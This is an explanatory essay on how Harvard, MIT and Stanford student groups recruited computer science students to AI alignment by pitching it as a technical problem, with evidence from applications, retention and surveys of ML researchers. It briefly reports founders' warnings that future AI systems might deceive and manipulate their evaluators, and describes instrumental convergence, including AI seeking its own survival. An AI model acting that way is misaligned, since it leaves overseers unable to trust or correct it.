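# Presenting AI alignment to computer science students as an interesting technical problem rather than a moral duty

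## What is the technical pitch, and what was it meant to replace?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI, which also includes governance. Many people in the field worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2022 two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), began recruiting strong computer science and mathematics students by presenting alignment first as an interesting technical problem and second as a very important one. The organizers thought this worked and advised other universities to copy it.

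Recruiting students is a kind of field-building, which the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as work to grow, shape or improve AI safety as an intellectual community. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Many members had concluded that advanced AI was among the largest threats to humanity and that very few people were working to reduce that threat. So the movement's student clubs did much of the early recruiting for AI safety.

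### Campus recruiting in early 2022

By mid-2022 there were more than 80 EA university groups. An organizer searching for campus groups with substantial AI safety programmes found 16, most of them EA clubs. They usually brought students in through the introductory fellowship, a weekly reading and discussion course. At Harvard, organizers also spent a semester handing out *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and hosting reading groups and weekly dinners on the subject.

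A former president of Columbia University's EA group later sketched the eight weeks of such a fellowship in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). It starts with the chance to do good with one's time and money, then covers the differences between charities, empathy for animals and, in week four, the end of the world. Week five covers longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now, and week six covers AI. The former president admitted that the sketch is a caricature, but maintained that it was close to the truth when the organizer was new and excited. Even allowing for exaggeration, a programmer with no particular interest in charity had to sit through five weeks of other topics before reaching AI. The course also didn't select for technical ability. In one cohort that the former president taught, two participants with no background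 in AI finished by naming AI safety as the world's most pressing problem.

Some people inside the movement already thought the philosophy was getting in the way. In February, Neel Nanda (2022) argued in *Post 45* that two factual claims were enough to make nearly the whole case. The first was that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a present-day lifetime, and the second was that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. Under most moral views, accepting either claim is reason enough to work on the problem. Nanda, who had just started at the AI company Anthropic, was sceptical of total utilitarianism and did not really identify as a longtermist, but saw no important way this changed what to work on. The argument was also tactical, since newcomers are right to be suspicious of strange ideas and each extra premise could put more of them off.

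Commenters on the EA Forum version, *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, doubted that the pitch could leave out ethics so easily. One pointed out that a large problem is a reason to change careers only if you also believe somebody has a plan for reducing it, and that a person already working on factory farming can reply that factory farming is important and neglected too. Another calculated that if $100 billion buys a 0.1% better chance of avoiding extinction, and you count only seven generations of 8 billion people, each life saved costs about $1,780, against roughly $4,500 for a well-regarded malaria programme. Given how uncertain the first figure is, the two are close enough that the danger alone doesn't obviously justify dropping everything for AI. (Someone replied that the price was below $10 billion, which would cut the cost per life to less than a tenth of that estimate.)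 Nanda granted that moral disagreements matter to some people but wanted them raised later, once the listener had taken the danger seriously.

### The Harvard group

Xander Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, came across arguments about the dangers of AI while doing machine learning research and started HAIST in the spring of 2022, The Harvard Crimson reported a year later. Davies announced the group on the EA Forum on 30 June 2022, when it was about three months old and had roughly 15 active members.

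Harvard already had outreach on effective altruism and existential risk, so the announcement explained why the university needed another club. A group devoted to AI safety could have a more focused mission and attract a wider range of members, because people could join for different reasons without settling their ethics first. It could also pitch the subject differently. Davies wanted people to see AI safety as one of the most interesting and exciting problems available, as well as a way to reduce existential risk or maximize utility.

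The website and the meetings followed from this: plenty of research, little general talk of existential risk. On Monday evenings members ate dinner together, spent about half of the two hours silently reading, and then argued about what they had read. The first semester's material included:

- interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations go on inside a neural network, as applied to transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models;
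- eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it actually knows;
- gridworlds, toy environments simple enough that a safety failure is easy to see.

Davies thought the research focus also helped the group's mood. Members could feel they were working to prevent the frightening outcomes, which is healthier than meeting once a week to talk about them.

### Three invitations to the same reading group

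Three kinds of invitation were now in play. The technical pitch leads with the research problems. The moral pitch leads with the duty or the opportunity to do good, and the risk pitch, which is Nanda's, leads with the danger, whatever the listener's ethics. The samples below are invented illustrations. All three advertise one imaginary group with the format that AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* describes, a weekly two-hour meeting with a free meal. (AISST, the AI Safety Student Team, is HAIST's later name.)

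> *This example illustrates a technical pitch.* A network can get a perfect score in training and still have learned the wrong goal. How would you find out? We read recent papers on interpretability and reward learning and critique them with people who do the research. We meet for two hours a week, and dinner is included.

> *Illustration of a moral pitch.* Your career is probably your best chance to help other people, including people who haven't been born yet. We think making AI go well is one of the most valuable things a technical student can do with a career. You're welcome to come and read with us for two hours a week, with dinner included.

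> *This is an illustration of a risk pitch.* Some of the researchers building advanced AI think there is a real chance that it kills everyone. You don't need a theory of ethics to find that alarming. We read the arguments and the work on prevention, and you can decide whether they hold up. We meet for two hours a week, and dinner is included.

The pitches differ in how much the reader has to accept first. The moral pitch requires a view about what one owes to others and a belief that AI is a good place to act on it. The risk pitch requires accepting a startling factual claim. The technical pitch requires only curiosity, which is its great advantage with a sceptical audience, but it postpones the question of why anyone should spend a career on alignment. Nanda's own case suggests that the justification for the work can differ from the day-to-day motive anyway. After making the whole argument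 from danger, Nanda admitted to finding it easier to get motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from being around others who took the work seriously.

A club makes separate choices about which subject to advertise, what reason to give students for caring, and whom to admit. Either an EA club or an AI safety club can recruit with puzzles or with appeals to moral duty. An organizer at Georgia Tech observed in June 2022 that to an average computer science student "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers, so a club with AI safety in its name has a marketing advantage, though probably a small one. HAIST changed the subject, the reason and the membership at the same time, so it is hard to credit any one change with what followed.

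### What the advice left in place

The organizers' advice allowed for discussing the risk. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written in December 2022 after an autumn in which their introductory course drew over 230 applicants, they said they had pitched their programmes as a way to explore "unique and interesting technical problems that also happen to be extremely important". They added that members ought to engage with what advanced AI could do to humanity, and that the programmes and social events covered it. Davies had likewise noted in June that any introductory course at the level the club required would necessarily discuss the risks from unaligned AI.

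The founders were also open about the risks in public. Davies and the deputy director, Max Nadeau, told The Harvard Crimson in March 2023 that future systems might learn to deceive and manipulate the people evaluating them, and Nadeau warned of a race to the bottom between the organizations building them. In the same article, Davies described AI safety first as "an interesting technical problem" and then as possibly one of the most important problems of our time.

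Other organizers went further. The one at Georgia Tech suggested leaving "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of publicity to look more mainstream. Unlike HAIST's advice about what to put first, this keeps readers from learning what the group is worried about.

### Why the first members prove little

Davies judged HAIST a success after one semester, and it was one by the usual standards of student clubs. Nearly everyone the organizers invited joined, and nearly all the active members were seriously considering careers in AI safety.

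But the organizers had recruited members by writing individually to people they already knew to be interested in AI safety and following up with each of them. They admitted only students who were considering a career in alignment, so the members' interest in such careers, the most impressive fact about them, was a condition of entry. All this came after the semester of books, dinners and reading groups about existential risk, to which Davies attributed a large part of the club's success. The students who enjoyed reading research papers together had already heard the case about danger and found it convincing enough to think about changing careers, so their enjoyment is very little evidence of how a technical pitch affects someone who has never heard of alignment.

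A commenter on the announcement had previously advocated "nerdsniping", which means hooking clever people with a puzzle they can't leave alone. The commenter had become unsure whether the idea held up and was pleased that it might have worked at Harvard. But they wondered whether it had worked because the standard outreach came first, and what would have happened without that stage.

That same spring, the EA group at Georgia Tech advertised a reading course on alignment by pointing to exciting research in deep learning, reinforcement learning and interpretability, in the context of making AI safe and beneficial. The course enrolled 33 people, about 30 of whom had no previous contact with the group. By the organizers' count, about 15 finished it planning to work in AI safety, though those plans may not have led to jobs. So a campus without Harvard's long preparation could fill a course with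 technical advertising. Still, some of the students already knew about AI safety from YouTube or elsewhere, everyone who filled in the interest form got a free book, and the course itself taught existential risk. The advertising may have attracted students who were then persuaded by the arguments about danger.

### Why aim at strong technical students?

George Stiffman, who had co-led the EA club at the University of Southern California, made a blunt version of the argument for this choice of audience in a post of 26 February 2022, *University community building seems like the wrong model for AI safety*. Many organizers were then considering shifting their EA groups heavily toward AI safety. Stiffman thought this a poor use of their time because fewer than 1% of the members would ever get a job in the field. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research,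 an AI safety organization, had drawn about a hundred applicants per place, most of them underqualified. He also thought it hard to sustain a community devoted to work that almost none of its members could do. In his view, organizers would do better to recruit, by building a pipeline that takes suitable people into AI safety jobs, even if they had to leave their clubs to do it.

One commenter argued that a 1% offer rate didn't mean a successful candidate had to be cleverer than 99 others, because the job advertisements had hardly any firm requirements and so attracted unsuitable applicants. The commenter thought AI jobs in general were a better comparison, since those are also hard to get and universities still have thriving AI clubs. Another commenter defended the vague advertisements because strict cutoffs can scare off talented people, and noted that three leaders of the field had either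 never started or never finished an undergraduate degree.

By then the disagreement had narrowed to whether student clubs are good at producing better applicants, since Stiffman's own reading of the figures implied that better applicants would mean more hires. The argument against clubs was that they spend much of their time on things other than building skills, and that organizers could send people to an existing online course and to workshops shared between universities. The argument for clubs was that students are more likely to engage with something local and in person.

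HAIST more or less adopted Stiffman's goal and pursued it through a club. Davies described the programme as a funnel for producing safety researchers, wanted separate training for different research roles, and told other groups to apply a similar admission standard even if it left them with five people. The technical pitch suits that plan because an invitation full of interpretability papers appeals mainly to students who can read them, so some selection happens before anyone applies. The pitch cannot select for concern about safety, and HAIST initially relied on its admission rule for that.

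## How did the Harvard and MIT groups use it, and did it work?

In the autumn of 2022 the organizers advertised across Harvard and MIT, beyond the people they already knew. Within three months one small reading group had become two large clubs, HAIST and MAIA. The organizers' advice to other universities is based mostly on that semester.

### The autumn campaign

The organizers sought out strong technical students by posting notices on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and on those of relevant degree programmes and student societies. This partly selected for technical ability, since a notice sent to a hard mathematics class reaches only the people taking it.

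The groups also recruited through friends, who are harder to ignore than a mailing list. Well-connected students in these circles advised on the outreach and recommended the programmes to people they knew, especially by direct message. Some of them had met in problem-set groups, where students do their homework together.

Davies did most of the work on the wording and tailored the emails and Slack messages to each audience. The main selling point was that the problems were interesting.

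A course that presents alignment as an interesting technical problem needs facilitators who can discuss research, and all but one had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and the organizers had recruited the majority of the facilitators over the summer. Sam Marks, who ran the course, adapted it from Richard Ngo's curriculum, AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) He expanded the seven weekly 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings, and participants did all the reading during them. This increased the total meeting time from 10.5 hours to 20, but the organizers found that participants understood the readings better, argued about them better and didn't seem to get tired.

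They kept adjusting the course as it ran. When a reading went badly with the groups that met early in the week, they tried to replace it before the later groups met, and sometimes they gave different groups different readings to see which worked.

The groups gave extra attention to participants who combined strong interest with strong technical skills, mainly by introducing them to professional researchers and organizations. Two retreats drew 85 people in all, including guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several participants at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. By then they had spent weeks on the readings and had met people who worked in the field, so the wording of an email probably explains little of the change.

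### From 230 applications to 60 participants

More than 230 people applied. The organizers enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 (roughly 46%) were still attending when *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* came out in December. The organizers had planned to spend more of the semester on engineering training and research, but they got so many good applicants that they focused on the introductory course instead.

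The number of applicants, 230, is the most direct evidence of how well the technical pitch worked. An invitation can get someone to apply, but whether they still attend in week eight depends much more on the course, the room and how much other work they have. But there is nothing to compare the 230 with, because the clubs had never run this course before and reported no trial in which similar students received a different invitation.

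EA courses offer a rough comparison. In autumn 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA student groups, helped organizers at seven universities launch new groups. *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update* (CEA Groups Team, Rothman and Gledhill, 2022) reports that 105 students completed a course with these groups, or about 15 per university. HAIST and MAIA kept about 30 per university, twice as many, but they had far more organizers than a new EA group usually has.

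The Harvard and MIT groups did worse on retention than CEA's online courses, however. About 67% of participants in CEA's courses attended at least seven of the eight sessions, and attrition was around 30%. Attrition at HAIST and MAIA was 54%, even though the organizers counted everyone who still came as retained, not just those who attended nearly every week. Factors other than advertising may explain this. The Harvard and MIT course was longer, and CEA's own completion rate fell to between 20% and 55% when it required write-ups for missed sessions. The figures are too weak to show that technical advertising attracts less committed people, and they give no support to the idea that it attracts more committed ones.

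Attrition was significantly higher at MIT than at Harvard. The organizers suspected that the causes were MIT's later start, its lack of an office, fewer friends taking part together, and a particular dislike of reading groups among its students. Both clubs used the same general pitch, so the pitch probably didn't cause most of the difference.

Two groups on AI governance still had 14 of their original 15 participants. This is weak evidence for advertising policy instead of interpretability, because the sample is small and retention may not measure how well an invitation works. A commenter guessed that most of the governance participants had already been interested in the subject, and wondered whether the technical groups, with about ten people each, had been too big.

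### The favourite topics came late

The organizers thought they had made one mistake that bears directly on the pitch. Many participants named recent interpretability research as their favourite part of the course. It covered:

- circuits, small parts of a neural network that carry out a recognizable computation;
- causal tracing, which means changing a network's internal activity to find out which parts of it produce an answer;
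- superposition, the way a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

This material came in weeks 7 and 8, after many people had left. Participants also liked specification gaming, where a system follows its instructions literally but not as intended, and goal misgeneralization, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in other situations. The organizers decided to look for ways to introduce the technical material earlier.

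The delay plausibly led some participants to leave, since the groups had promised interesting technical problems and then made people wait for some of the best ones. But only the people who stayed could name week 8 as their favourite, and those who left might have liked it less. Some support comes from the University of Southern California, where an organizer had combined AGI Safety Fundamentals with ML Safety Scholars, a course built on coding projects and published machine learning papers. The organizer had the impression that students preferred ML Safety Scholars, particularly the coding.

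One of the Harvard and MIT organizers, however, saw a benefit in the slow start. Several weeks on safety give people who are excited about AI in general but don't care much about making it safe a chance to leave before the technical teaching begins. On this view, some of the 70 or so departures were desirable. The attendance figures don't show how many students left because they got bored waiting for the mathematics and how many left because they found they weren't interested in safety.

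MAIA also started a reading group on the science of deep learning, which served as a small test of nearly pure technical content. The organizers originally intended it as outreach. It ended up with around eight active participants and was good for experienced members and for generating research ideas, but it worked less well at bringing in new people. The group presumably demanded more background than an introductory course, so this is only weak evidence against the technical pitch, though it suggests that interesting material isn't enough by itself to attract newcomers.

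### Five times the applications at MIT

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had helped to set up MAIA and had previously run Stanford's EA group, compared the two kinds of programme in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" means community building. Jeyapragasan reported that MIT's AI safety programmes had drawn about five times as many applications as its EA programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. The ratio was higher still among applicants with relevant backgrounds. The alignment programmes had around two dozen participants who had significant research experience or had done well in international competitions, such as the mathematics and science olympiads, while the EA programmes had very few. Jeyapragasan thought that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge showed roughly the same pattern, with slightly lower ratios, but warned that the samples were small and the groups young.

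This is good evidence that AI safety is an easier subject to recruit for than effective altruism. It is very weak evidence about which reason for caring works best, because the two sets of programmes covered different subjects. An MIT student who likes machine learning has an obvious reason to apply for a course on AI and no such reason to apply for one that begins with charity, whichever pitch the invitations use. Jeyapragasan gave a similar explanation, that outreach on a specific subject naturally attracts people who are good at it.

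The EA group at Stanford had seen the effect before the university had a separate alignment club. When the group advertised a dinner with an alignment speaker on mailing lists, some of the people who came were new to the organizers. Some of these newcomers had heard of the introductory EA course and decided not to apply. At Carnegie Mellon, according to a comment on Jeyapragasan's post, hardly anyone went to both AI safety events and EA events.

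Testing the technical pitch would mean advertising one course to one mailing list, emailing half the people about the research problems and the other half about the danger or the duty, and comparing who applied and who stayed. HAIST and MAIA were not far from being able to do this, since they had several versions of their messages and enough applicants to notice a large difference. But they matched each version to its audience, which made sense for recruiting but made it impossible to isolate the effect of the wording.

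### Other explanations for the turnout

Even the organizers' list of what had worked doesn't isolate the pitch. Its first item, "well-targeted outreach", covers both the technical emphasis and the use of friend networks. Several other things could have helped:

- HAIST had a new office in a good location. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid $250,000 to rent and refurbish it for a year, or nearly $17,000 for each of the 15 or so active members the club had that summer. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office* dates the grant to August 2022, just before the campaign.
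- More than a dozen organizers each worked over ten hours a week on the courses, the office and the retreats, which comes to at least 120 hours a week between them. Several were working mostly full time.
- Students joined along with their friends, more so at Harvard than at MIT.
- Harvard and MIT are among the most selective universities in the world, and they had enough PhD students with relevant research experience to lead 13 groups.
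- At Harvard, the campaign also came after the semester of outreach on existential risk described in *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*.

These factors don't all affect the same figures. The office probably did more to keep people coming than to get them to apply, and the organizers' account of MIT's troubles supports that. The friend networks, the organizers' time and the choice of universities could all have raised applications directly. A club with two part-time organizers and a borrowed classroom could copy the wording and get a much smaller response. The organizers recognized part of this problem and told smaller groups to make one or two programmes great before expanding.

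The collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT, both in November 2022, came too late to have caused the applications. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of EA's largest donors, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November (HISTORY.com, 2025, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*). GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the discussion site LessWrong, lists the organizers' update under 2 December. Any group that had reached week 8 by then must have started by about mid-October, so its members had applied well before either event. The FTX collapse could in principle have put off a few participants in the last weeks of the course, but ChatGPT had been out for only two days when the update appeared.

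Jeyapragasan's later fivefold ratio covers the whole academic year, during which the FTX scandal hurt EA's reputation and ChatGPT made AI front-page news. Both changes would tend to widen the gap between the two kinds of programme, though ChatGPT probably mattered more. Jeyapragasan thought the scandal had affected students less than expected, since most saw it as a story about cryptocurrency, and cited a survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had also heard of FTX.

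### Copies on other campuses

The clubs kept growing. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and roughly 50 other students in its fellowship. In July, the Anchorage Daily News reported that AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Columbia and New York University, over the previous year and a half.

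The spread to 20 universities is weak evidence that the technical pitch works, because Open Philanthropy was paying for much of the expansion. Its university fellowship gave undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. It also gave $387,741 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a non-profit whose work included supporting the Harvard and MIT clubs. With that much money available, student groups would probably have multiplied with almost any pitch.

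The new clubs did not all use the same slogan. Stanford AI Alignment split off from Stanford's EA group in the spring of 2022, partly to reach students who might be put off by EA. Its founding plan, Gabriel Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* (2022), credited Davies and Michael Chen of Georgia Tech with much of the model. But Mukobi wanted a wider range of students than Harvard did, including people in policy and social science. Mukobi's draft invitation opened with the prospect of AI turning out very badly and mentioned an "exciting and growing field" only afterwards.

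The email that Mukobi sent to Stanford's mailing lists that September emphasized risk and didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. It promised a world without disease or poverty if people managed to give AI human values, and warned of human extinction or permanent disempowerment if they failed. It also offered free bubble tea. Mukobi emailed the lists again after an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in AI development, this time with links to recent warnings. By July, 100 students had completed the club's introductory and intermediate discussion groups. Stanford's club had copied Harvard's choice of subject and much of its structure, and it filled its groups while talking openly about extinction, though by the second round ChatGPT and newspaper coverage were helping it recruit.

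## Do technical people respond better to technical material than to arguments about danger?

None of the groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford tried two different invitations on similar students, so the belief that technical people prefer a technical pitch rests mostly on evidence about machine learning researchers. There is decent evidence that these researchers like technical material more, but much weaker evidence that such material changes what they do.

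### Eight readings rated by about 28 researchers

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reported a small pilot study. Vael Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three major machine learning (ML) conferences and gave them all the same eight introductions to AI safety. Between 28 and 30 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Taking the three ratings together, the researchers ranked the materials roughly like this:

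1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (the introduction and first three posts)
2. Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (a talk)
3. Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*
4. John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment*
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (a talk)
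7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*
8. Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (a talk)

The pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith, which argue most directly that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, came last. In written comments, the researchers complained repeatedly about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. Gates and Burns thought the bottom three were great, so they weren't reporting what they had hoped to hear. They concluded that the field needed more short technical primers and lists of problems an ML researcher could start on immediately.

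The exact ranking is shaky. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and a commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 29% of the time. The gap between the top and the bottom is more likely to be real, but it's hard to say what caused it. The researchers could see who had written each piece, and several of the authors they preferred were well-known ML researchers. One commenter wanted a rerun with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, although Gates isn't an AI researcher and still came second. (Gates was also running the survey and hadn't yet paid the participants, but they seemed happy to criticize.)

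Everyone also received the materials in the same order: Russell and Bowman, then Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates and Schulman. Carlsmith's talk was the first detailed argument for danger and came right after the essays people liked best, so a different order might have produced different scores. Gates's talk came second to last and still did very well, so fatigue doesn't explain the result.

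### Did they like the essays because the danger was missing?

LessWrong readers of Gates and Burns raised a more serious problem. Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read it and carry on with their career as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field and hear the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Another pointed out that an article with no mention of AI risk could have won, because Gates and Burns asked whether people liked the material, agreed with it and found it informative, but not whether it had changed their mind or their research.

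This objection seems right about Steinhardt but not about Gates, whose whole talk is about alignment and existential risk. The talk describes how roughly 100 ML researchers responded to the arguments, so audience members could hear their own doubts taken seriously. Researchers may tolerate a lot of discussion of extinction if it comes with evidence and addresses their objections.

"Technical" isn't a perfect description of Steinhardt's winning piece either. It contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from the failures of existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about far more advanced ones. This makes it quite different from the interpretability papers that HAIST showed students.

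### What worked in conversation

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations that Marius Hobbhahn had while a PhD student in Germany. Most were with other PhD students, and the count includes quick chats at posters and talks to groups. People were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously when the conversation started from existential risk, and more likely to find the topic interesting when it started from interpretability or the difficulty of controlling AI systems. Hobbhahn advised starting with a technical problem and generally leaving out extinction unless somebody asked.

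Hobbhahn also found that detailed arguments about how deep learning could go wrong, like Cotra's, usually worked well, but Cotra's piece was rated seventh out of eight in the pilot. Both results can be true, since a person explaining an argument can answer questions and skip the parts that aren't working. Still, Hobbhahn's finding makes it harder to attribute the low ratings to the argument itself.

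Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive people Hobbhahn spoke to, and the few professors were the most dismissive. Student organizers may therefore have an easier audience than the pilot implies, and less need to avoid talking about danger. But this is one person's recollection, and Hobbhahn's pitch, seniority and examples all changed over the years.

People who liked the topic rarely changed what they did, even if they agreed that AI safety was a very big problem and knew they could contribute. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound more like safety. Hobbhahn had more success suggesting a topic close to someone's current work, such as reward design for a person already working on reinforcement learning.

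The University of Southern California students preferred coding assignments to conceptual readings, but many members still weren't convinced that AI posed an existential risk this century, according to their organizer's comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. The organizer planned to add more conceptual discussion.

### Direct arguments about danger also change minds

In February and March 2022, before the pilot, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two major ML conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the claims that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Both questions described the outcome as dangerous, so the interviews addressed risk fairly directly. Five or six months later, 51% said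 the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

Those are impressive figures for one conversation, even though the researchers were self-reporting to their interviewers. They were less keen on changing fields. Of the 55 who answered about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and Gates had tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the uninterested wanted examples of the problem in current systems. So the argument about danger got the researchers' attention, and they then asked for roughly what the technical pitch offers.

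Arkose, a non-profit that recruited experienced ML professionals into safety research, used both technical material and arguments about danger in calls averaging 37 minutes. Its staff introduced catastrophic risk and then discussed research close to the person's expertise. They held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, before Arkose closed for lack of funding. About half gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those, or about 40% of everyone called, said the call had accelerated their involvement. But only 2.3% of the people Arkose approached responded, so those who took part were unusually willing to listen.

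The most recent evidence comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then presented counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched answers from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

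The change in the median makes the shift look bigger than it was, because people chose from broad bands and the median jumped by a whole band. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Answers moved most among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their answer while none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it.

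Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, measured opinions immediately after the event and acknowledged that people may have felt pressure to agree. Only 13 of the 89 participants were students. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The event is good evidence that newcomers who choose to attend a talk about extinction can find it persuasive, but it provides little evidence about computer science students who would have ignored the invitation.

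### How much do AI experts already know?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. 33% knew at most the name of the alignment problem itself.

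Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to think people overstated catastrophic risk. Field suspected that some scepticism comes from not having heard the arguments. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about alignment, and a survey can't separate the two explanations.

Agreeing that researchers should be concerned also takes fairly little commitment. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their single greatest worry about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. An organizer who opens with extinction is therefore starting from a worry that few researchers put first. Only 4% named alignment and control, so the technical pitch doesn't start from their main worry either, though it doesn't need to.

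Field also ran a small experiment in which each expert read one of four randomly assigned texts: Russell's essay from the pilot, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. The experts found Russell's essay the most convincing, but Field found no clear difference in how much the texts changed their beliefs. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reading people like will change their minds.

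### Selling skills and careers instead

Josh Clymer, who had run marketing for Columbia's EA group, thought it was a mistake to advertise either ideas or dangers. One of the group's posters invited students to scan a code and talk about AI, but it drew no applications from talented ML students. He believed this was because ambitious students want to build careers more than they want philosophical discussions.

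Clymer's model for an AI safety club was ML @ Berkeley, a club of about 50 students who spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects without pay. It accepted around 7% of applicants, and its projects often became published papers. An AI safety club could likewise emphasize projects, skills and talented colleagues, and make discussions of existential risk a smaller part of its programme. Organizers at Oxford ran similar projects but put them after an introductory course, because they worried about training people for capabilities research.

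The success of an ML club shows that students want ML careers, but it doesn't show whether mentioning careers attracts better applicants. Experiments elsewhere have had mixed results on that question. In *How to Attract Talent?*, Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues (2025) varied the job advertisements of a large European technology firm. Emphasizing career advancement raised applications for entry-level jobs by 35% and attracted more applicants whom the firm wanted to interview. The increase in applications came from men.

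In *Answering the call* (2026), Robinson, Meyer and colleagues randomly varied emails advertising a tutoring job to students at Grand Valley State University in Michigan. Mentioning the pay nearly tripled the application rate, while messages about helping children, building a career or meeting people had no effect. Yet applicants named those benefits as their main reasons for applying. Asking students why they joined an alignment club may therefore be a poor way to find out which invitation would recruit more of them.

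### The test nobody has run

To compare a technical invitation fairly with one about danger, organizers would assign them to students at random and keep the sender, subject line, deadline and free dinner the same, so that only the reason given for coming differs. They would have to send individual emails, since everyone in a Slack channel sees the same post, and give each student a personal link to match applications to invitations. They should also record applicants' technical background and views on AI risk before the first meeting, because the invitation that draws more applications could still attract a worse group of applicants.

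Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) describes US police recruitment postcards that appealed either to service or to the challenge of the job, a choice similar to that between a moral pitch and a technical one. In Chattanooga, 0.60% of people who got the challenge postcard applied, compared with 0.32% of those who got the service postcard and 0.21% of those who got none. The challenge message also did best when the researchers pooled results from three cities, but the service message, unlike the challenge message, significantly raised the proportion of black applicants. Other messages did best in South Bend and Tacoma, so a result from one campus might not hold at another.

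The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that 2% of students apply after one invitation and 3% after the other. Organizers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of students per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Each product multiplies the share of students who apply by the share who don't, which measures how much the results vary by chance. The total is about 7,600 students, which is feasible at a large university, since the tutoring experiment emailed 15,860, according to Brookings' *Connecting college students with enriching work experiences*. Detecting a bigger effect takes far fewer students, about 1,140 per version to tell 2% from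 4%.

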